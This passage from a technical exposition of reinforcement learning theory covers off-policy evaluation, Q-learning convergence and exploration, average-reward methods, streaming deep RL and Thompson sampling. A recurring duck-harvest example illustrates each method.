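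When the law is fixed, the analyst can reweight states instead of histories. Let w(s) be the discounted share of time that the new policy would spend in state s, divided by the share of the record spent there. For the cautious policy from a high start, with γ = 0.9, the discounted shares are 0.591 for the high state and 0.409 for the low one. The record is split evenly between the two states, so w is 1.18 and 0.82 respectively. Let η(s, a) be the new policy's probability of action a in state s divided by the behaviour policy's, which here is 2 or 0. The product w(s)η(s, a) never exceeds 2.4, however long the record is.

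Kallus and Uehara combine estimates of these ratios with estimated action values q. Writing v(s) for the average of q over the new policy's actions, their estimator is

(1 − γ) × v(start) + average of w(s) × η(s, a) × [r + γ × v(s′) − q(s, a)],

where s′ is the next state. It estimates 1 − γ times the discounted value, which is 0.591 here. The first part is what the estimated action values imply by themselves, and the second part corrects it with the observed rewards and transitions.

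If the action values are right, the bracket averages zero after every state and action, by the Bellman equation, so wrong ratios do no harm. If the ratios are right, weighting the record by w and η reproduces the new policy's own visits, and any error in q cancels between the two parts. With an infinite record, the duck example gives:

| Action values used | State ratios used | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
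| Correct | All set to 1 | 0.591 |
| All set to 5 | Correct | 0.591 |
| All set to 5 | All set to 1 | 0.500 |

Statisticians call this property double robustness. Kallus and Uehara prove it formally for transitions drawn independently. Their theorems for a single trajectory make the stronger assumption that both estimates converge and that the product of their errors shrinks faster than 1/√T, though each estimate may converge quite slowly on its own. In a simulated taxi problem, they ran single trajectories of 50,000 to 400,000 steps and added noise to either the ratios or the action values. At 400,000 steps, their estimator had the lowest mean squared error in every setting.

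An analyst with one trajectory also has to fit w and q on different years from those where the formula uses them. Kallus and Uehara split the record into four consecutive parts and apply the formula to each part using w and q fitted on a part that isn't next to it. Mixing makes the two parts nearly independent.

They also derive an efficiency bound, a lower limit on the variance of regular estimators. For T transitions it is 1/T times the average of

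w(s)² × η(s, a)² × [r + γ × v(s′) − q(s, a)]².

The limit is derived for independent transitions, but the estimator also reaches it on a single trajectory, so the factor of 7 for correlated years disappears. With the true q, each year's bracket has mean zero regardless of what happened in earlier years, so the corrections are uncorrelated even though the states are correlated. The theorem still requires mixing, but slow mixing no longer increases the leading term of the error.

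For the cautious policy the average is 1.04, so the standard error is 0.01 after 10,000 years and 0.19 after thirty, if the large-sample formula holds for so short a record. Always opening the season is worth 0.446 from a high start on the same scale, which is 0.145 less than the cautious policy. That difference is smaller than the thirty-year standard error, so thirty years of coin tosses would not reliably show which policy is better, even with the best possible estimator.

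### More runs or longer runs

Shi and colleagues construct confidence intervals that work with either many runs or long ones, and that narrow as 1/√(nT) for n runs of length T. They fit only the action values, because they consider density ratios hard to learn and the quality of the fit hard to check. If T grows, their method requires the starting state's influence on the chain to decay exponentially fast. This condition is unnecessary when T is fixed, because separate runs are independent.

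Their theorem has another condition, which in effect limits how far the evaluated policy may depart from the behaviour policy. They show that it holds for a stationary record in which the agency chose at random in at most a fraction 1 − γ² of the years (19% when γ = 0.9) and followed the evaluated policy in the rest. When the coin-tossing record is analysed with a table, the condition fails for any γ above 0.71. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work there, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

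Learning the policy from the same record creates another difficulty. In the duck example with γ = 4/7, opening and closing the season in a low year are equally good. The estimated best policy can then keep switching between them as data arrive, and the usual standard error never stabilizes. Shi and colleagues divide the record into blocks in time order, learn a policy from the blocks so far, evaluate it on the next one, and average the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The order matters because each policy must depend only on data from before its evaluation.

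Liao, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Batch Policy Learning in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, study the opposite case to the agency's, fixing the length of each run and letting the number of runs, n, grow. They have studies of mobile health apps in mind. They estimate the long-run average reward of every policy in a class with p parameters, again by combining density ratios with a kind of action value, and choose the policy with the highest estimate. Its gain falls short of the best in the class by at most order √(p/n). Short runs are enough to estimate a long-run average if the transition probabilities are fixed and the runs together cover every state and action, because the runs then reveal those probabilities, which determine the average. Under those conditions, a thousand duck populations watched for two years each would provide enough data. With a single population, n is 1,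 so the bound doesn't improve however long the agency keeps counting.

Qi and Liao (2020), in *Robust Batch Policy Learning in Markov Decision Processes*, replaced n with the total number of decisions, n × T, and obtained the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor. The result requires the recorded process to be stationary and to mix exponentially. They also judge a policy by its worst average reward over all state distributions within a distance c of its long-run distribution. This protects an agency that doesn't know how long it will use the policy or which state it will start in. With c = 0.1, the cautious duck policy scores 0.4 instead of 0.5, because the population might be high in only 40% of the years evaluated.

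| Work | What it guarantees | What has to grow | Dependence within a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antos and colleagues | Discounted value of a learned policy | Length of one run | Exponential mixing |
| Kallus and Uehara, fixed law | Discounted value of a given policy | Length, with one run or more | Mixing |
| Shi and colleagues | Confidence interval for a given or learned policy | Either number or length | Exponential forgetting, only if length grows |
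| Liao and colleagues | Gain of a learned policy | Number of runs | No mixing of the record required |
| Qi and Liao | Worst-case average reward of a learned policy | Number times length | Exponential mixing |

All five assume the data come from a behaviour policy that does not learn across runs, and the results for long runs also assume that this policy stays fixed over time. If a learning algorithm chose the actions, ordinary confidence intervals can fail.

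### Average reward without a discount factor

An agency that cares about the long-run average can't get a useful guarantee by letting γ approach 1 in the bound of Antos and colleagues, because the factor in front grows without limit. It is 180 at γ = 0.9 and 19,800 at γ = 0.99.

Fitted Q-iteration, a simpler relative of fitted policy iteration, has the same problem. Each round fits a new Q to the observed reward plus γ times the highest current estimate at the next state. The target is fixed during the round, so ordinary regression works without a second function. Fitting errors of size e in each round add up to at most e/(1 − γ). Without discounting, K rounds can accumulate an error of Ke, and the estimates grow by about the optimal gain each round.

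Lee and Ryu (2025) stabilise the undiscounted version with an anchor, which pulls every new estimate part of the way back to the starting one. Their analysis covers weakly communicating MDPs and extends to data from a single trajectory. If the starting estimate is zero and the pull is a constant λ, each round multiplies the undiscounted target by 1 − λ, which is the same as discounting with γ = 1 − λ and shrinking all rewards by that factor. Errors again add up to at most e/λ. A weaker pull brings the problem closer to the average-reward one but lets more error accumulate. For the ducks, any λ below 3/7 leads to the right policy, because the cautious policy is optimal for every γ above 4/7. An analyst who doesn't know the transition probabilities wouldn't know this threshold.

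### Actions missing from the record

In the earlier example, the agency never closes the season in a low year, so the chance u that a low population would recover within a year of a closure is unknown. Every value of u fits the record equally well, so no method can estimate u from it. The gain of the cautious policy is u/(u + 1/4), which ranges from 0 if a low population never recovers to 0.8 if it always recovers within a year.

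Kallus and Uehara therefore assume overlap, which means that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the new policy would take, and that the record covers the states the new policy would visit. Evaluation needs no further coverage, so an agency that never closed the season in a high year can still evaluate the cautious policy, which never does so either. Learning the best policy needs more, and Antos and colleagues require every action in every state, because their algorithm may have to evaluate any greedy policy along the way.

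When an action is missing from the record, some methods fail more visibly than others. A density ratio for that action has a zero in the denominator, which an analyst will notice. A fitted action-value function still extrapolates an estimate from other states and actions, and its output doesn't show that the estimate depends entirely on the assumed functional form. A shared model can legitimately fill the gap if biologists have good reason to believe it, but the evidence then comes from the biology rather than the record.

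Rare actions cause a milder form of the problem. If the agency had closed the season one year in ten, regardless of the population, thirty years of data would contain on average fewer than three years with both a low population and a closed season, and less than one recovery. Q-learning, which updates its estimates step by step as data arrive, similarly needs more data when some pairs of state and action are rarely visited.

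Estimates can also be wrong when the record omits something that affected both the action and the outcome. Suppose officials closed the season mainly in drought years but did not record the weather. Closed low years would then show fewer recoveries than a rule of always closing in low years would produce, and a longer record would only make the analyst more confident of the wrong number. Kallus and Uehara note that their results carry over to causal questions under the usual assumption that, given the recorded history, the choice of action does not depend on anything else that affects the outcome. This assumption is guaranteed if officials chose by coin toss, but usually not for an agency's old records.

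## Q-learning along one trajectory

The methods so far go through a finished record many times. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, uses each observation once, as soon as it arrives. It keeps only a table of estimated action values, one for each state-action pair, and never estimates transition probabilities. For the ducks, the table has four entries.

Suppose the agency takes action a in state s, collects reward r, and finds the population in state s′ the next spring. It then updates one entry:

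Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β × [r + γ × max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)],

where max Q(s′, ·) is the highest entry for the new state. The entry moves a fraction β, the step size, of the way towards the target r + γ × max Q(s′, ·).

With γ = 0.9, β = 0.5 and a table of zeros, three years might go like this:

| Year | Population and season | Harvest | Next population | Target | Change in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
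| 1 | High, open | 1 | High | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | High/open: 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | High, open | 1 | Low | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | High/open: 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | Low, closed | 0 | High | 0 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | Low/closed: 0 to 0.3375 |

The third year has no harvest, but its entry rises because the closure led to a high population, whose value in the table is already 0.75. Value spreads backwards through the table in this way, one transition at a time. After three years, these two entries are still far below their correct values of 5.91 and 4.09.

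The agency updates only the visited entry because in year 3 it saw what followed a closed season in a low year, not what would have followed an open one. With a generative model, it could draw a next state for each of the four pairs and update the whole table at once. This is called synchronous Q-learning, and the single-stream version is called asynchronous.

Q-learning needs only one observed next state per update, whereas minimising squared Bellman residuals needs more. Q-learning doesn't square the target, so for a given Q-table, the target's average over possible next states equals the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Small update steps average out the noise in individual targets.

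### When the table converges

Watkins and Dayan (1992) published the first convergence proof in *Q-learning*. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1994), in *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-learning*, connected it to stochastic approximation, the theory of solving equations from noisy evaluations. For a finite MDP with bounded rewards and γ below 1, the table converges to the optimal action values with probability 1 if two conditions hold:

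1. Every pair of state and action occurs infinitely often.
2. For each pair, the step sizes at its visits add up to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum.

The proof relies on a contraction. If the entries of two tables differ by at most d, the right-hand sides of the Bellman equation computed from them differ by at most γd. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a fixed policy, and the bound still holds when the best action is chosen at the next state. The average target is therefore closer to the true value than the worst entry in the table is, and repeated updates bring all the entries toward their true values.

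A step size of 1/k at the k-th visit satisfies the second condition, but a constant step size does not, and the entries keep fluctuating with each new observation. Steps can also shrink too fast. With a step size of 1/(k + 1)² at the k-th visit, half of an entry's starting value would stay in it forever.

The theorem gives no rate, and convergence can be extremely slow even without noise. In world A of the dam example, the reservoir yields 1 every year with certainty, so its value at γ = 0.9 is 10. Starting from zero with step sizes 1/k, Q-learning's estimate reaches only 7.6 after a million years, because the k-th update removes a fraction 0.1/k of the error. A constant step size of 0.01 would bring the estimate within 0.1 of the true value in about 4,600 years.

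The first condition is necessary too. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, prove that if the chain can leave some state for good, there is a starting table from which the largest error never falls below a fixed level, whatever the step sizes. In the variant where habitat loss permanently ends the high state, the entries for high years may stay wrong, but this is harmless because the agency will never use them again. The error is harmful if the agency never closes the season in a low year, because it then fails to learn an entry it needs.

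### How long it takes

Chen, Chi and colleagues give a rate for a fixed behaviour policy, from a theorem by Li and colleagues (2024). It depends on two properties of the chain of states and actions:

- The smallest visit frequency, μ_min, is the long-run share of steps that the rarest pair of state and action receives.
- The mixing time, t_mix, is the number of steps after which, from any start, the probability of any event concerning the current pair is within 1/4 of its long-run value.

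Up to constants and logarithms, every entry is within ε of its true value with high probability after

1/(μ_min × (1 − γ)⁴ × ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min × (1 − γ))

steps. Suppose the rarest pair gets one step in a hundred, γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1. The first term is then 100 × 10,000 × 100, or 10^8. Even with a mixing time of 1,000 steps, the second term adds only a million. Dependence between successive steps therefore matters mainly at the start, while a rare pair slows learning throughout.

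We can see why by dividing the stream into windows of about t_mix/μ_min steps. In each window, every pair occurs at least about t_mix times with high probability. One window therefore makes at least as much progress as t_mix rounds of synchronous Q-learning, so known results for the synchronous version carry over. The argument also works without mixing, as long as there is some window length within which the chain visits every pair with probability at least 1/2.

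Under the coin-tossing policy, the ducks have μ_min = 1/4 and a mixing time of four years, so the first term is 4 million years and the second is 160. The efficient estimator of the cautious policy's discounted value has a standard error of about 0.1 after 10,000 years. The 4 million is a worst-case figure for all systems with the same μ_min and discount factor, but part of the difference comes from Q-learning itself. Li and colleagues proved that the amount of data Q-learning needs sometimes grows as the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), whereas for methods that estimate the transition probabilities it grows only as the third.

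The extra factor comes from taking a maximum over noisy estimates. If two actions are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the higher estimate is too high by 0.56σ on average. Q-learning uses this overestimate in the targets for earlier states. The example used to prove the lower bound includes a state with two identical actions, where the overestimate still builds up even though the choice doesn't matter.

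Temporal-difference (TD) learning evaluates a fixed policy with the same kind of update as Q-learning, but without the maximum over actions. Peng (2026), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data*, proves a bound for it that grows with the third power of 1/(1 − γ). If the data come from the policy being evaluated and its rarest state gets one step in a hundred, the leading term for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 is 10^7, compared with 10^8 for a fourth power. Peng also replaces the mixing time with the longest expected travel time between two states when the chain runs backwards. The bound therefore covers periodic systems, such as an inventory whose state includes the season. Such a chain never mixes, because the starting season determines the season at every later date, but its travel times are finite.

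### A chain that random play rarely crosses

The smallest visit frequency can be very small even in a simple system. For example, a learner might move along a row of positions numbered 0 to 20. One action moves it forward one position, or keeps it at 20 once there, and the other returns it to 0. A depleted population would behave like this if it recovered only after 20 closed seasons in a row and lost all progress whenever the season opened.

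A learner that always moves forward takes 20 steps, while one that tosses a coin at every step takes 2^21 − 2 steps on average, or about 2.1 million, because it needs 20 forward moves in a row.

When a coin flip chooses each action, each action at position 20 has a long-run frequency of 1/2^21. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the first term of the bound is therefore about 2 × 10^12. Yet the diameter is only 20, and the mixing time is at most three steps because earlier steps have no effect after a return to 0. Fast mixing and short travel times therefore don't guarantee that a behaviour policy collects useful data. The difficulty here comes from the policy, which chooses each action independently and so rarely produces the sequence of actions that leads to position 20.

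### Letting the learner choose its actions

In practice the learner usually uses its current table to choose actions. With ε-greedy exploration, it chooses a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest entry otherwise (this ε is unrelated to the accuracy above). With Boltzmann exploration, it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where λ is the temperature. In a low year the correct entries are 4.09 for a closed season and 3.88 for an open one. With these entries, the agency would open the season 45% of the time at temperature 1 and 11% of the time at temperature 0.1.

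Neither rule solves the chain problem. If the only reward is at position 20, a table that starts at zero stays at zero until the learner first reaches that position. Both rules choose actions at random until then, and reaching position 20 this way takes about 2.1 million steps on average.

Nanda and Chen analyse a mixture of the two rules with constant ε and temperature, assuming only that the MDP is communicating. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows as one over the accuracy squared, as with a fixed behaviour policy, but the other factors are much larger. With two actions, one of them is (2/ε)^(4r + 2), where r is the number of steps needed to connect any two states. For the chain with ε = 0.1, this factor alone exceeds 10^106. In their simulations, Q-learning also converged more slowly when the learner chose its own actions than under a fixed policy.

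In exchange, the learner's own behaviour improves. But if it explores at a constant rate, it keeps making deliberate mistakes. An agency that has learned the correct table but still chooses at random one year in ten has a gain of 0.48 instead of 0.5. To remove this loss, the exploration rate has to decrease toward zero.

The earlier proofs do not cover fading exploration. Under a given policy, a full step multiplies the worst error by 1 − μ_min × (1 − γ) on average. In the duck example, this factor is 0.975 when the agency decides by coin toss. If the agency follows the cautious policy but still opens the season in one low year out of a thousand, μ_min is at most about 0.0005 and the factor is 0.99995. As exploration fades, the factor approaches 1 and the time between visits to rare pairs grows without limit, but the earlier proofs needed fixed bounds on both. The chain also changes at every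 step because the policy depends on the table, and at a low temperature a tiny change in the table can reverse the agency's choice.

Singh, Chandak and colleagues overcame these problems in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (February 2026). They compare the table with an imaginary one whose updates use the long-run average under the current policy instead of the single observed transition. They first bound the distance between the two tables, then show that the imaginary one still approaches the optimal values if exploration fades slowly enough. This gives the first regret bound for Q-learning with its standard update.

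Their regret is based on the difference, at each state the learner visits, between the best discounted value from that state and what the learner can expect to collect from then on. It is the sum of these differences, multiplied by 1 − γ. Like γ-regret, it doesn't count the harm of having reached a bad state.

In Boltzmann exploration, the learner lowers the temperature as 1/(b × ln n), where n is the step number. The probability of choosing an action that looks worse than the best one by d is then about n^(−bd) times that of choosing the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a Q-value estimate can be wrong by as much as 10, so b has to be small enough that the learner keeps trying actions whose values it greatly underestimates. But with a small b, the learner also keeps choosing actions that really are slightly worse.

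The bound after N steps is the sum of two terms, of order N^(1/2 + 4a) and N^(1 − bΔ/2), up to logarithms. Here a = b/(1 − γ) can be at most 1/8, and Δ is the smallest gap, over all states, between the value of the best action and that of a worse one. For the ducks, Δ is 0.21 and the best exponent is 0.9987, which is practically linear. With the b that gives this exponent, an agency that already had the correct table would still open the season in 49% of low years after a million years. Even at the largest possible gap, 1/(1 − γ), the best exponent is about 0.94.

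With smoothed ε-greedy exploration, the exponent in the regret bound no longer depends on the gap. At step n, the learner picks a random action with probability ε_n and otherwise uses Boltzmann exploration. The temperature falls as a small power of n, and once it is low, the learner behaves almost like an ε-greedy one. Singh and colleagues prove that the regret can be made arbitrarily close to order N^(9/10), but the temperature then has to fall very slowly, by no more than about half over the first million steps. The exploration probability then falls roughly as n^(−1/10), so after a million steps the learner still picks a random action about a quarter of the time. Halving the bound on average regret takes about a thousand times as many steps, compared with four times for optimism-based methods, whose regret is of order √N. In multi-armed bandit problems, ε-greedy exploration achieves regret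 of order N^(2/3), but it is not known whether Q-learning can match that.

### Q-learning for the long-run average

As in fitted Q-iteration, the entries keep growing without discounting. Relative value iteration (RVI) Q-learning, which Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar introduced in 2001, therefore subtracts a reference number, such as one fixed entry of the table, at each update. They proved convergence for systems in which one particular state recurs under every policy, but gave no rate. The analysis is harder because a Bellman update without γ is not guaranteed to shrink errors.

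Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle*, recover a contraction by pretending that the system stays where it is half the time. One version of their algorithm needs only ordinary transitions from a single trajectory and uses the target

r + ½ × [max Q(s, ·) + max Q(s′, ·)].

This change preserves the optimal policy and prevents errors from travelling around a cycle of states without shrinking. The entries still grow, but only the differences between them matter. The step sizes must depend on how often each state-action pair has occurred, or frequently visited entries would outgrow the others. With a fixed behaviour policy that tries every action, the number of steps needed grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. In a test on a periodic system with four states, the error fell at the predicted rate.

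They assume that some state is reachable from every other under every deterministic policy. The duck example violates this, because under the perverse policy the population never leaves its starting state. Adding rare immigration and hard winters would satisfy the assumption, but the bound would still be too large to be useful. It contains a factor of 2^(6K) or 2^(8K), depending on the version, where K is the longest expected time to reach the chosen state under any policy. If such events happen once in fifty years, the smaller factor is about 10^90.

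*O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, November 2026) does cover the ducks. It proves that in any finite weakly communicating MDP, the greedy policy's expected shortfall in gain falls as 1/n after n rounds of updates. This is faster than the usual 1/√n because there are only finitely many deterministic policies. In the duck example, every deterministic policy except the cautious one loses at least 0.3 a year from some starting state, so the shortfall is zero once the table is accurate enough to rule the others out. The constants depend on the system, and the paper's formula gives a factor of about 10^12 for the ducks.

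However, each round requires a new sample for every state-action pair, so this rate applies to a generative model. Chen, Chen and colleagues leave weakly communicating systems to future work. Lee and colleagues obtain their single-trajectory guarantee with another method, anchored value iteration.

### Neural networks in place of tables

When almost no state occurs twice, as with camera images, engineers replace the table with a neural network that predicts action values. The convergence theorem, rates and regret bounds above no longer apply, because they depend on a separate table entry for each state-action pair, whereas updating a network for one state changes its predictions for others.

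When Q-learning uses a parameterized function instead of a table, its updates can push the parameters away from their correct values. Suppose a function with a single parameter w assigns value w to one state and 2w to another, and there are no rewards, so the correct w is zero. After a move from the first state to the second, Q-learning with γ = 0.9 changes w by β × (1.8w − w), which pushes any nonzero w further from zero. The update also changes the second state's value, which a table would have left alone. With β = 0.1, a hundred such updates multiply w by about 2,200, unless updates elsewhere pull it back.

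Most deep reinforcement learning programs store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, which reduces instability. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) tests two standard programs with the buffer cut to a single transition, so that each transition is used for an immediate update and then discarded. The programs are DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and SAC, which also trains a network to choose actions. Neither learned stably, even after tuning, and the paper calls this failure the stream barrier.

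"Stream" here refers to a restriction on memory, whereas the agency has a single history but can keep its old counts and reuse them. The DQN tests also used Atari games, which restart when a game ends. The experiment therefore shows that discarding data is harmful, but not how well a neural network would learn from one history without resets. There is much less evidence on that question. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found only two earlier empirical studies of the particular difficulties of tasks that never end.

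Researchers have since weakened the stream barrier. In a table, a step size of 0.1 moves an entry a tenth of the way to its target, but in a network the same step size can barely change a prediction or push it far past the target. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) sets each step size to remove roughly a fixed fraction of the prediction error. The resulting programs often perform as well as those with replay buffers. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues, 2026) also trains the network to predict its own future internal representations, so that it learns more from each transition. This improved on earlier streaming methods in three collections of games.

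Physical robots are closer to the agency's situation because they can't replay a fall. According to *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), robots have learned simple tasks, such as reaching with an arm, from scratch in a stream, but learning to walk on four legs this way is too inefficient. The researchers therefore train a policy first in many parallel simulations and use the stream only to adapt it. The simulations supply the replicates that a single robot lacks, but building them requires enough prior knowledge of the robot.

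## Thompson sampling with a parametric model

Q-learning starts from an empty table and does not use what biologists know about ducks. An agency that trusts a model that has only a few unknown parameters can learn from every year, even if no state ever recurs, but it still has to decide when to experiment. In 1933, William Thompson proposed choosing between two treatments by assigning each with the probability that it is the better one, based on the evidence so far.

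The simplest way to follow this rule is to draw one model at random from the posterior distribution (the probabilities of the candidate models given the record) and act as if it were true. In the nest-box example, suppose the agency starts with equal odds on its two models and the new boxes fail in the first year. The true model then has a probability of 0.3. A greedy agency would return to the old boxes permanently, but with Thompson sampling it tries the new boxes again with probability 0.3 each year, after an average wait of 3.3 years. If failures outnumber successes by two, the average wait is 6.4 years. As with Kumar and Becker's method, the agency never abandons the new boxes for good.

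Hu and colleagues designed a version of Thompson sampling for a single stream of data with too many possible actions to list. A health department that can treat 20 people out of 100 on a given day has more than 10^20 ways to choose them. Hu and colleagues therefore search over a limited class of policies instead of over actions. One such class ranks people by a weighted score of a few features and treats those at the top, so the department only has to choose the weights.

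### What would have happened otherwise

To define the best policy, Hu and colleagues need to describe what would have happened under actions the agency didn't take. They use potential outcomes, which specify the population that would have followed each possible sequence of seasons. Three assumptions connect these to the record:

- Consistency: the population on record is the one that the actions actually taken would produce. This fails if an "open" season meant different things in different years, say because wardens enforced the limits only sometimes.
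- Sequential ignorability: given the record so far, the choice of action is independent of all the potential outcomes.
- Positivity: this is the earlier condition that all relevant actions keep being tried.

Together with the Markov assumption, these make it possible to compute any policy's expected reward from the transition probabilities. An algorithm that chooses the actions itself satisfies sequential ignorability by design, because its choice depends only on the record and a random draw. Sequential ignorability can fail if officials overrule the algorithm for reasons that aren't in the record. Hu and colleagues expect officials to overrule it at times, because a random draw can lead to a decision that experts find unacceptable, such as closing the hunting season when duck numbers are at a record high. Hu and colleagues regard learning under such interventions as a pressing open problem.

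### The five steps

Each year, the algorithm does the following:

1. It simulates the system under the current sampled parameter and finds the policy with the highest expected discounted reward over r years.
2. It takes the action that this policy prescribes for the current state.
3. It observes the next state.
4. It refits the parameter to the whole record by maximum likelihood.
5. It draws a new parameter from a normal distribution centred on the estimate, with covariance Ω/t, where Ω is also an estimate. If the draw falls outside the permitted range, the algorithm moves it to the nearest permitted value.

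Hu and colleagues call this approximate Thompson sampling because it ignores rewards after r years and replaces the posterior with a normal distribution. Both approximations save a lot of computation when the likelihood is slow to evaluate.

### How fast the value gap shrinks

Their first theorem concerns the gap in discounted value between the best policy in the class and the policy chosen at time t. With high probability, this gap is at most a constant times

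√(r/t) + γ^r.

The second term accounts for the error from stopping the simulation after r years. Rewards are at most 1 in size, so those after year r change a policy's value by at most γ^r/(1 − γ).

The first term comes from the error in the sampled parameter, which the theorem assumes to be of order 1/√t. A wrong parameter gives simulated histories the wrong probabilities. The difference in log-likelihood over r years is the parameter error times a random quantity that grows as √r, so the product is of order √(r/t). A longer simulation thus reduces the second term but gives the parameter error more time to matter. Hu and colleagues recommend setting r to log t/(2 log(1/γ)), rounded down, which makes γ^r about 1/√t. For γ = 0.9, this gives:

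| Years of data, t | Years simulated, r | √(r/t) | γ^r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16 | 0.730 | 0.185 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 0.179 | 0.034 |
| 100,000 | 54 | 0.023 | 0.003 |

The unknown constants multiply these numbers, so they show the rate of improvement and not the size of the gap.

The theorem requires the log-likelihood to change at most linearly with the parameter. This condition is stricter than it looks, since even a normal distribution with an unknown mean violates it because of the quadratic term in its log-likelihood. The violation seems harmless, because close to the true parameter the quadratic term adds only about r/t over r years.

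The choice of starting point matters more. Hu and colleagues measure value from the first state of the stream, and their algorithm optimises that value. The theorem therefore describes how well the policy of year 1,000 would do if the agency could go back to year 1. If the class of policies is restricted, the best policy from the first state may not be the best from the current one.

### The radius of regret

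Some problems tolerate larger parameter errors than others. Suppose the agency knows everything about the ducks except u, the chance that a low population recovers in a closed season, and that the true value of u is 0.25. With γ = 0.9, the cautious policy is optimal for every u above 0.09, and always opening the season is optimal below that. The agency therefore finds the best policy unless its sampled u is more than 0.16 too low, in which case it loses 1.45 in discounted value, starting from a high population.

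Hu and colleagues call this tolerance the radius of regret. For a permitted loss δ, it is the largest distance from the true parameter within which every parameter leads to a policy that loses at most δ. Here it is 0.16 for any δ below 1.45.

Their second theorem bounds the probability that the gap exceeds δ. The main term has the form

K₁ × exp(−K₂ × t × ρ²),

where ρ is the radius for a loss of δ/5, so half the radius requires four times as much data. Another term falls exponentially in t/r², up to factors that depend on δ and the radius. The theorem also requires a long enough simulation. For γ = 0.9 and δ = 1, r must be at least 41, and the recommended r doesn't reach 41 until about year 5,650.

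If the radius is positive even for δ = 0, then with probability 1 the algorithm eventually chooses an optimal policy every time. The radius is always positive when there are finitely many policies and their values vary continuously with the parameter, because a policy that is strictly worse under the true parameter is also worse under all nearby ones. If the agency could instead choose any harvest quota from a continuous range, a tiny error in the parameter would usually change the best quota, and the radius for δ = 0 would be zero.

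The duck example shows why the mistakes stop. Under the cautious policy, half of all years are low years with a closed season, so the estimate of u has a standard error of about 0.61/√t. Sampling u adds as much noise again. By the normal approximation, the sampled u falls below 0.09 with probability 0.03 in year 100 and about 3 in a billion in year 1,000. The sum of these probabilities over all years is finite, so such draws occur only finitely often.

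### Learning from self-chosen actions

Both theorems assume that the sampled parameter approaches the true one at rate 1/√t. With independent patients, standard theory guarantees this under mild conditions. In a single stream, earlier parameter draws determined which actions the agency took and therefore what it could learn, so whether the assumption holds depends partly on the algorithm's own behaviour. Hu and colleagues derive the rate from the asymptotic normality of the maximum-likelihood estimate, which they also assume, citing general results for dependent data.

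The conclusion can contradict this assumption. If the algorithm eventually takes only optimal actions, it stops collecting data about parameters that affect only the other actions, so its estimates of them can't converge at rate 1/√t. When the radius for δ = 0 is positive, the assumptions can therefore hold only if following the optimal policy is enough to learn every unknown parameter.

Whether the optimal policy keeps producing data about u may depend on u itself, which the agency is trying to learn. If u is 0.25, the optimal policy closes the season in every low year and keeps producing data about u. If u is 0.05, the optimal policy always opens the season, the population settles in the low state, and the agency gets data about u only when it departs from that policy by mistake.

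Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, calculated how many such mistakes occur in a bandit problem, which has actions but no changing state. With normal posteriors, the learner tries an inferior action about 2σ² log T/Δ² times in T steps, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a single reward and Δ is how far the action's average reward falls below the best action's. With σ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.2, that is 115 tries in 10,000 steps and 173 in a million. The standard error of the inferior action's estimated average reward therefore falls only from 0.047 to 0.038, whereas it would fall by a factor of ten if it shrank at the rate 1/√T.

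This slow learning does little harm in itself, because the learner knows least about actions that it has good reason to avoid. Thompson sampling can therefore work well where the theorems of Hu and colleagues don't apply, but only if the covariance in step 5 reflects how often the agency has tried each action. Suppose that by year 10 the new boxes have succeeded in one of four tries, although their true success rate is 0.7. The standard deviation of a single outcome is about 0.5. If the agency draws the new boxes' success rate with a standard deviation of 0.5/√4, the draw exceeds the old boxes' success rate of 0.5 with probability 0.16 each year, and the agency tries the new boxes again after about six years on average. If it instead uses 0.5/√t, as the theory's fixed Ω implies, this probability is 0.06 in year 10 and keeps falling, so there is about a two-in-three chance that the agency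 never tries them again.

### When the assumption is plausible

The 1/√t rate is most plausible when the agency learns regardless of which actions it takes. In the mallard model of Hu and colleagues, next year's number of ponds depends on this year's number but not on the harvest rule. Every year therefore provides evidence about the two unknown coefficients, and even a greedy agency would learn them.

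Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024) study this favourable case in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*. They assume that there are finitely many candidate parameters, that every action in every state helps distinguish them, and that the system can move from any state to the neighbourhood of any other in one step. Under exact Thompson sampling, the expected probability of drawing a wrong parameter and the expected loss in discounted value then both fall exponentially with time. The loss is measured from the state the learner has reached, not from the initial state.

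Gimelfarb and Kim (2023), in *Thompson Sampling for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes with Uninformative Actions*, also assume finitely many parameters. In their setting, total regret stays bounded if the learner regularly visits a state in which the optimal action is informative under every candidate parameter. For example, a shop can't observe demand for a product that has run out, but restocking an empty shelf is optimal whatever the demand is, and it lets the shop observe demand again. The nest boxes don't meet this condition because the false model recommends the old boxes, which are uninformative.

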